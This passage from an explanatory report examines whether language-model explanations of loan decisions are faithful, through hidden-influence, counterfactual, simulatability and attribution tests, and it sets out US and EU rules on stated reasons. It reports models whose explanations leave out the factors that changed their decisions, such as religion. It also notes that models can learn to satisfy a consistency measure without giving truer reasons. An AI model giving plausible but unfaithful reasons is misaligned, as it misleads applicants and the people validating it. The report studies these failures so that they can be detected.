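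These effects may differ in size at a real lender. The prompts lacked credit scores, which probably gave the neighbourhood more influence, and they didn't use the chat format the models learned in training.

### When the reasoning never mentions what changed the decision

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a characteristic of a loan application changed a model's decision, and whether the model cited that characteristic. They used 2,500 synthetic applications and seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model suggested characteristics that might matter, and software then created pairs of applications that differed in each one. A characteristic counted as a hidden influence if McNemar's test showed a significant difference in decisions and the tested model cited the characteristic in at most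 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

All seven models had at least one hidden influence on their loan decisions. Five favoured women, by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, Claude treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

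The racial and ethnic influences that Arcuschin and colleagues detected all favoured minorities, the opposite of what Bowen and colleagues found. The studies used different models, and Arcuschin and colleagues let theirs reason before deciding, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A lender can't assume that its own model has the same bias as another model, or that any bias runs in the same direction.

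To check the method, the researchers told one model to secretly favour certain characteristics. The method detected 85% of these planted biases. The 30% threshold is a matter of judgement, though, and the method can't detect an influence that nobody thought to test.

Altered applications can also be unrealistic. One of the study's applicants was a Hindu called Miguel Garcia, and a model may react to this possible but unusual combination of name and religion instead of to the religion itself. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed characteristics, mostly to avoid changing more than one thing at a time, but some flawed pairs of applications probably remained.

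When details of an application are correlated, changing only one can produce an unrealistic applicant. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, notes that changing an applicant's race but not their postcode can describe someone who rarely exists in the real population. The study instead compares applicants with real people from the other group who have similar finances. This avoids unrealistic applicants, but the remaining financial differences could explain why the decisions differ. A lender could use both methods and put more trust in an effect that appears in both.

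### Making the change that the explanation promises

Some explanations tell refused applicants what change would have led to approval. To test such a claim, the lender makes exactly that change to the application, gives the new version to the model in a fresh conversation, and checks whether the model now approves it.

The invented applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 35% and an estimated risk of 31.0%, and the lender refuses anyone above 25%. Each percentage point of debt-to-income adds 0.06 to the log-odds, so we can work out what three possible promises would do:

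| Promised debt-to-income ratio | Estimated risk | Decision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 27.3% | Refused | False |
| 30% | Just under 25.0% | Approved | True, and close to the smallest change that works |
| 20% | 15.4% | Approved | True, but asks for three times the necessary cut |

When an explanation says that a change to the application would flip the decision, it is valid if making the change does flip it, and minimal if no smaller change would. An applicant needs both. Someone told to lower a figure to 20% might give up, even though they could have reached 30% and that would have been enough.

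*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested validity by having seven open models make a decision, rewrite the input so that the decision would change, and decide again on the rewritten version. One dataset contained 70 hypothetical decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. In another, the models decided whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows how often the rewritten input produced the intended decision. It leaves out Gemma-2-9B, which rarely produced a usable rewrite on these datasets.

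| Model | Hypothetical decisions | Income | Income, with the earlier conversation visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 67% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 68% | 99% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 84% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 84% | 34% | 50% |

The last column shows why the changed application needs to be tested in a fresh conversation. With the earlier exchange still in its context, Mistral-Small almost always gave the answer it had been asked to aim for. When a real applicant cuts their debts and applies again six months later, the model won't have that earlier exchange in its context.

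On these two datasets, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' figures mostly show larger models producing valid changes more often than smaller ones, although their paper says that smaller models tended to do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) also found an advantage for larger models. It tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences, and the share of valid changes rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

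Both studies also asked the model to identify the reasons for its decision before suggesting a change, which often made the suggested change less likely to flip the decision. On the hypothetical decisions, Llama-3.3-70B's validity fell from 90% to 47%. Kalyvas and colleagues found that with this prompt, the model's edits more closely matched the words people considered important but flipped its decision less often. A lender that chose its prompt by how reasonable the advice sounded could easily pick the worse prompt.

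Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a different problem in stronger models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on simple predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Each prediction used only two to four inputs, so they could run every possible combination through each model and find the smallest change that flipped its answer.

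When the prompt asked only for a change that would flip the answer, o3's suggestions always did so, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 suggested the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Averaged over all models and datasets, only 2.9% of suggestions were the smallest possible change.

When asked for the smallest change, the models made the opposite mistake and changed too little. On the income data, the average share of valid suggestions fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the exact minimum in 15% of cases overall, and more capable models had no clear advantage. Random variation doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers tested one model with 50 wordings of the income question, 91% of its failed suggestions failed with every wording.

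In credit, the same errors would be telling an applicant to clear all their debts and triple their income, or promising that a slightly smaller loan would be approved when it wouldn't. Lenders can avoid both by using software to try a range of smaller loans or lower debts, run each through the model that decides, and find the smallest change that would get the loan approved. The language model then only has to put that change into words.

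Even a promise that passes may later fail if the applicant's other circumstances change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example from German credit data, where a decision tree refused an applicant for having no savings. Saving more than 100 marks would have changed the decision, but not if the applicant also opened a checking account, which few applicants would guess. Changes in an applicant's circumstances also tend to happen together, so a test that changes one input at a time misses their combined effect. For example, someone who pays off a debt may use up their savings, and moving to a better-paid job resets their time in employment.

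None of these studies reports separate results for loans, so the most useful test for a refused applicant still lacks proper evidence from credit data.

### Predicting the model's answers to similar cases

A good explanation should also help someone predict the model's decisions on other applications. If a model rejects the invented applicant and gives the missed payment as the reason, an observer should expect it to rate a similar applicant with no missed payment more favorably.

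*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested explanations from 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a question about a person and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second person, who differed from the first in at most two recorded characteristics. They made each prediction twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The experiment used 7,000 such pairs of people from seven datasets. Both people in a pair usually came from real records, which avoids most of the odd combinations of characteristics that invented applicants can have.

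The main measure is normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 80% of answers correctly without the explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so NSG is 30%. Zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they misled the observers. Every model had a positive NSG, from 11% to 37%.

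This evidence is strong because it covers recent models, uses realistic cases and holds up with different prompts and observers. But observers might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. The researchers checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's |
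|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped more than another model's, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is small, because explanations from another model, which had no access to the first model's internals, still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from general knowledge that the models share. A lender's validator most needs explanations where the model does something unusual, and self-explanations will probably be least informative there.

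In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. On the income data, this happened more often when the second person differed from the first in education level or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age had little effect.

These results can be reconciled with the failures in the other tests. Knowing roughly which facts a model weighs is enough to improve predictions about similar people, but finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision requires knowing exactly where that reversal happens. The hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found were also small. If religion changes one decision in twenty, an observer who never hears about it will still predict nearly all of the others correctly. A model's explanations can therefore do well on average in this test while omitting the fact that a particular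 applicant most needs to know.

The observer test is also limited, because text can help people predict a model's output without describing how the model works, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed. The study included data on incomes and on a bank's marketing campaign, but none on loan defaults. A lender could run the same test on its own past applications, using only pairs of similar borrowers and a second language model.

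### Editing the explanation before the decision

If a model writes its explanation first, as LEXMA does, a tester can check whether the decision depends on it. The steps are:

1. Stop the model after the explanation and before the decision.
2. Delete the explanation or change its conclusion, for example from "the debts are manageable" to "the debts are too high".
3. Let the model continue from the edited text.
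4. Compare the new decision with the original one.

Another test is to edit the model's written reasoning before it decides on an application. If the model then refuses an applicant it had approved, the text influenced the decision. If edits rarely change the model's decisions, the text has little influence on them. Lanham and colleagues ran tests like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), including one that added mistakes to a model's reasoning, and found that how much models depended on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks.

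It is safer to change how the explanation weighs the facts than to change the facts themselves. If the application gives an income of $68,000 and the tester changes it to $6,800 in the explanation, a careful model should notice the mistake and ignore it, and would then fail the test despite responding correctly. With LEXMA, the tester would also have to edit the private reasoning that comes before the explanation.

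An explanation can pass an editing test and still be incomplete. When Claude Sonnet 4 described the same debt-to-income ratio in two different ways, the decision may well have followed from each description. If so, religion influenced the decision by changing the description. An editing test would detect the link between the explanation and the decision but miss the influence of religion, so lenders also need the hidden-influence test.

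The test doesn't apply when a model decides before it explains, as in AlMarri and colleagues' prompt. Nobody seems to have published an editing test on credit decisions, although LEXMA would be an obvious candidate for one.

### Comparing the inputs behind the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2024, works even when the explanation comes after the answer. Unlike the other tests, it needs attributions, which measure how much each word of the prompt contributed to the model's answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. The score runs from −1 to +1 and is high when the same words mattered for both.

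An answer can be a single word, but an explanation is a whole passage, so the method needs a way to measure a word's effect on a passage. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) do this in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* with the log-probability of the full text:

log P(explanation | prompt) = Σ log P(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

If hiding "missed payment" in the prompt makes the model much less likely to write that explanation, those words contributed a lot to it.

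Admoni and colleagues then compare the two rankings of inputs with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. Suppose the inputs, ranked by their influence on a refusal, are debt, missed payment, income and job length. Ranked by their influence on the explanation, they are income, debt, missed payment and job length. The differences, in the first order, are 1, 1, 2 and 0, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Income differs most because it ranks first for the explanation but third for the decision.

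A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. The explanation "Your income played no part in this decision" depends heavily on the word "income" in the prompt. If the refusal also depended heavily on income, the score could be high even though the explanation is false. The method also doesn't check the direction of an effect, so "your high income counted against you" and "your high income helped you" could score about the same.

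The calculation is also slow, and Parcalabescu and Frank's evaluation covered only about 100 examples per test. Admoni and colleagues replaced SHAP with LIME and a faster gradient-based method, which let them score about 428,000 explanations written by two small Llama models. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, not assessing credit.

Explanations of the same answer varied widely. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote five explanations for each answer. When measured with LIME, the best of the five had an average correlation of 0.32 and the worst 0.05. A lender with enough computing power could generate several explanations and keep the most consistent one, without further training.

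### Training for consistency

Admoni and colleagues used these differences to train the models. They took the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five explanations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. In its standard form, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)) ] )

where y₊ is the preferred explanation, y₋ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original model. The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the inconsistent explanation to the consistent one.

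The training made explanations more consistent with answers, including on datasets the models hadn't trained on, and didn't reduce accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data brought much smaller gains.

But the gains didn't carry over between attribution methods. A model trained to be consistent according to LIME wasn't noticeably more consistent according to the gradient method. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the two methods define an input's relevance differently. But the models may only have learned to satisfy a particular measure. If their explanations had come closer to the reasons for the answers, both methods should have shown at least some improvement.

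A lender that tried this on credit decisions should therefore judge the result with a test not used in the training, such as the one with 200 pairs of postcodes. It should also test the exact version of the model it plans to use. Lenders that run models on their own machines often compress them by storing the parameters less precisely. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues ran CC-SHAP and the test from Turpin and colleagues on six open models, and found that compression usually made explanations slightly less faithful, by up to 3.9%. The effect was smaller in larger models.

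## Using generated explanations in denial notices and bank review

A lender whose explanations pass these tests still has to decide where to use them, and that decision depends largely on what the law requires of a stated reason.

### What counts as a reason in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state its reasons or explain that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones for the refusal. A notice breaks this rule if the only reason it gives is that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

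The official commentary on Regulation B goes further by requiring that the reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason even if it would sound strange. The commentary gives the example of a car's age, which a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, US law requires a faithful explanation, and a plausible one isn't enough.

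The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A lawful notice can therefore leave out most of the wording that language models get wrong. But listing a factor still implies that it counted against the applicant, so listing income for the invented applicant would be false however the notice was worded.

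A denial notice that gave "loan grade" as the reason would probably be too vague, because a lender's own grade is much like a score, and a notice cannot cite a failed score. In Pratama and Tseng's model, the loan grade seems to stand in for earlier defaults.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used a report from an outside company. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the lender must then name the company that supplied it. An applicant refused over their rental history has different rights depending on where the lender got the record. A language model can't determine the record's source from a list of attributions, so the lender's software has to supply it.

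### Two circulars that no longer apply

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. FedFin's policy analysis, *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, notes that lenders were responsible even if a third party supplied the model.

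A year later, CFPB (2023) said that a lender using AI cannot rely on the checklist of reasons on the bureau's sample forms when none of them accurately describes the real reason.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, but the regulation they interpreted, Regulation B, still stands. According to its appendix, checking the closest reason on the form isn't enough if that isn't the factor the lender used. Applicants can also sue without the bureau's help, for their actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. The withdrawal did remove the explicit warning about approximations, and lenders now have less reason to expect the bureau to ask how they validated their SHAP values.

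The bureau has since weakened other parts of Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on 29 October 2026 over the removal or narrowing of three protections. The bureau's proposal of November 2025 covered lending practices that are discriminatory in effect, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it did not change the duty to give reasons.

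### Supervisors' remarks and Colorado's law

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said developers struggle to make models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He also wanted to reduce the risk that AI reinforces bias in consumer lending. Most of the speech dealt with financial markets, and a governor's remarks aren't binding, but replicability is a useful test for generated text. If a hosted language model changes every few months, a lender may be unable to recreate a letter it sent last year, though it can still save the letter, the prompt and the name of the model version.

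In July, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, put more weight on innovation. According to FindKnowDo's *Two Fed Views on AI*, she left each bank to decide when and how to innovate, but treated AI that directly affects credit decisions as a more serious matter. PYMNTS reports that the OCC, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

Colorado's approach focuses instead on data. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes.

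A list of data doesn't show which item mattered, so it can't replace a statement of reasons, but it may help some applicants more. If the invented applicant's missed payment was a recording error, removing it would lower the log-odds from −0.8 to −1.5 and the estimated risk from 31.0% to 18.2%, below the lender's limit of 25%. Better wording in the refusal would not change the estimated risk. The UK experiment by Belton and colleagues gives some support to Colorado's approach, since people who saw a plain overview of the data were best at spotting wrong decisions.

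### The European rules

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In the case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

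The court suggested that a company might meet that standard by showing how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

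Prose has a clear advantage here because many applicants would find a SHAP table as hard to read as a formula. However, the word "actually" is a problem for an autonomous explainer because it has to guess what the scoring model did. The court's suggestion about changed data also fits the invented applicant well, since software can calculate how far the debt-to-income ratio would have to fall for approval.

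A credit agency, rather than the lender, may owe the explanation. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the same court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Lenders have their own duties under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation and a review of the decision.

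The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system a further right, to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the system being high-risk, applicants probably can't rely on it before then. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR may remain the more important rule for credit.

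### From attributions to a short list of reasons

Income comes off the invented applicant's list because it helped the application. The debt-to-income ratio and the missed payment remain, and a lender has to decide what to compare them with.

Under Regulation B's commentary, a lender using a scoring system can choose the reasons for a denial by finding the factors where the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Measuring SHAP values against all applicants is close to the first method. The table shows both methods applied to the invented applicant, using contributions to the log-odds and assuming that the average applicant is at the baseline. The averages for applicants who only just passed are invented.

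| Input | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap from all applicants | Gap from those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Missed payment | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Income | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Debt is the main reason for the denial when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the missed payment is the main reason when the comparison is with those who just passed, because people near the limit also tend to have high debts. Both answers are correct and legally acceptable. The lender should choose one comparison method in advance and apply it to everyone, rather than let a language model decide which reason mattered most.

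The next step is to translate each input into a reason code, a fixed phrase that the lender has approved. Using phrases from the bureau's sample form, the core of the notice could be:

```
We are unable to approve your application.
The principal reasons are:

1. Excessive obligations in relation to income
2. Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
```

Even this short list requires a fact that the attributions don't contain. The sample form has a separate phrase for poor credit performance "with us", so the input has to show whether the applicant missed a payment to this lender or to another one. A language model that received only "missed payments: 1" would have to guess.

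Fixed codes are safer for this part of the notice because a person can read all of them before anyone uses them. A model with 24 inputs might need a few dozen phrases, while a language model can write the same reason in thousands of ways. But fixed codes can also be unfaithful. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, none of the specific codes available to the models covered the neighbourhood. If a real scoring model uses something unusual, such as a phrase in a loan officer's notes, the lender needs a new code that describes it. A language model could draft that code once, for a person to approve.

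Generated text is most useful below the list of reasons. It could explain that the applicant's debt payments are 35% of income, compared with an average of 20%. It could also put the reason codes into simpler English or another language and answer the applicant's questions. The text should not add reasons that aren't on the list, and software should check it against the list. If the text fails the check, the lender can leave it out and the notice is still complete.

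### A notice, a memo and a validation file

Every statement in a notice to an applicant has to be true, so a low average error rate isn't enough. The lender needs automatic checks on each text before it goes out, and evidence that the attributions are stable for that applicant. It also has to keep the application records and the notice for 25 months in most consumer cases, so someone can investigate a complaint.

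The lender is responsible for a false reason in a denial notice, no matter who built the language model. Regulation B excuses an "inadvertent error", meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake made despite procedures reasonably adapted to prevent it. It's unclear whether a reason made up by a language model would count. A lender that checked every explanation would have a much better argument than one that sent them out unread. Either lender would have to correct the mistake as soon as possible.

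A mistake in a memo for a loan officer can do more damage than one in a denial notice, even though the applicant never sees the memo, because it can change the decision. Suppose the memo wrongly presents the invented applicant's income as a weakness, and the officer refuses the loan for that reason. Under the commentary on Regulation B, when a person makes the decision, the stated reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed. The notice would then have to cite income, which was the officer's real reason, though a mistaken one.

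If an application falls into a grey area after scoring and an officer refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. The lender therefore needs a record of what the officer relied on, as well as the attributions. The memo the officer reads should show the signed attributions next to the generated text. To find out whether officers read the attributions, a lender could give them practice cases in which the text of some memos reverses the direction of an attribution, and count how many of these errors they notice. The lender still answers to the applicant, even though the officer is responsible for the judgement inside the bank.

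A validator's file has a different purpose, which is to support critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and the OCC called this "effective challenge" when they described good validation in 2011. A fluent summary of the model's behaviour isn't evidence for this analysis, because the validator has to test the summary too. The file should contain the attributions, the comparison group, the prompts, the model versions, the complete texts and the results of every check, including the failures.

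The file should also show how many texts someone checked by hand. If a random sample of n texts contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A sample of 300 with no mistakes therefore rules out error rates above about 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 100 false notices among 10,000 refusals. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 texts with no mistakes. The validator is responsible for the quality of this testing, and the bank's management is responsible for using a model whose weaknesses the file describes.

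### What banks are known to do

It is hard to find public evidence of a bank letting a language model write the reasons in its denial notices. The known uses are mostly internal. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, describe institutions experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values, rules or policies into text for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. They warn that the text may be plausible without being faithful.

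Their own evidence comes from interviews with 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. Speed and cost determined whether a system was practical, and ease of understanding affected whether people used and trusted it. This last finding calls for caution because fluent text makes any system seem easier to understand. The sample is too small to show how many banks use language models this way.

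Supervisors have better figures on AI in general than on generated explanations. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete one. A firm that only partly understands its scoring model is poorly placed to notice when an explanation of it is wrong.

Some of the more detailed work from inside a bank concerns attributions rather than prose explanations. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo developed a way to divide the difference in score between a refused applicant and a reference applicant among the inputs. The method needs only a limited number of runs of the scoring model, and it makes the comparison explicit, which helps a bank defend its choice of reasons. FinRegLab's *Events*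 page describes a study of whether commercial diagnostic tools give lenders what they need for denial notices, fair-lending reviews and model risk management.

### Should the scoring model be readable by design?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders should use interpretable models because a separate explanation of a black-box model can't be completely faithful. If it reproduced everything the model computes, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

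This argument doesn't fit SHAP perfectly, because SHAP values always add up to the prediction. But two correct SHAP calculations can still produce different reasons for the same applicant. With a readable model, such as a short scorecard or a small set of rules, people can see directly how it reaches a prediction.

Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least on tables of meaningful inputs such as credit records. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, a team including Rudin entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried. Evite and colleagues cite research that found explainability reduced accuracy only slightly for some financial models.

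Other data show a larger gap in accuracy between simple and complex models. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the neural network would rank them wrongly about 21% of the time, compared with 27% for the logistic regression. Better ranking can mean fewer refusals for people who would have repaid, and those people may care more about getting the loan than about getting a perfect explanation for a refusal.

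The gain didn't reach everyone equally, though. Alcarva also measured the disparate-impact ratio, which is a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by everyone else's, so 1 means equal rates. It was 0.67 for the logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. A correction during training raised the network's ratio to 0.84 while keeping an AUC of 0.765, which beats the uncorrected logistic regression on both measures. This supports the case for stronger models, but a fair comparison would also correct the readable model and use a better one than logistic regression. Some readable models add up a separate curve for each input, so they can capture a risk that is high at both extremes.

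Supporters of stronger models also point to new kinds of data. Evite and colleagues cite a study in which details such as a customer's email provider predicted default as well as credit bureau scores did, and could help people with little credit history. But a lender can also use such data in a readable model, and "email provider" would be an odd reason to give for a refusal with either kind of model.

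Choosing a readable model would remove one of the two places where an explanation can go wrong, because the contributions would come straight from the model. The lender would still have to check the text, since Phi-2 or GPT-4o mini could reverse the direction of an input's effect in a ten-line scorecard as easily as in an XGBoost model. With a model that simple, though, a fixed sentence for each line of the scorecard might be all the explanation an applicant needs.

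A lender can work out how many more of its loans would default if it used a readable model. It could train the best readable model it can, set that model and the opaque one to approve the same number of past applicants, and compare the defaults. If the readable model led to 5 more defaults among 10,000 loans, the lender would find it hard to justify the opaque model and all the checking that its explanations require. If it led to 200 more, the lender would have a serious argument for keeping the opaque model, provided that the explanations also passed their checks.
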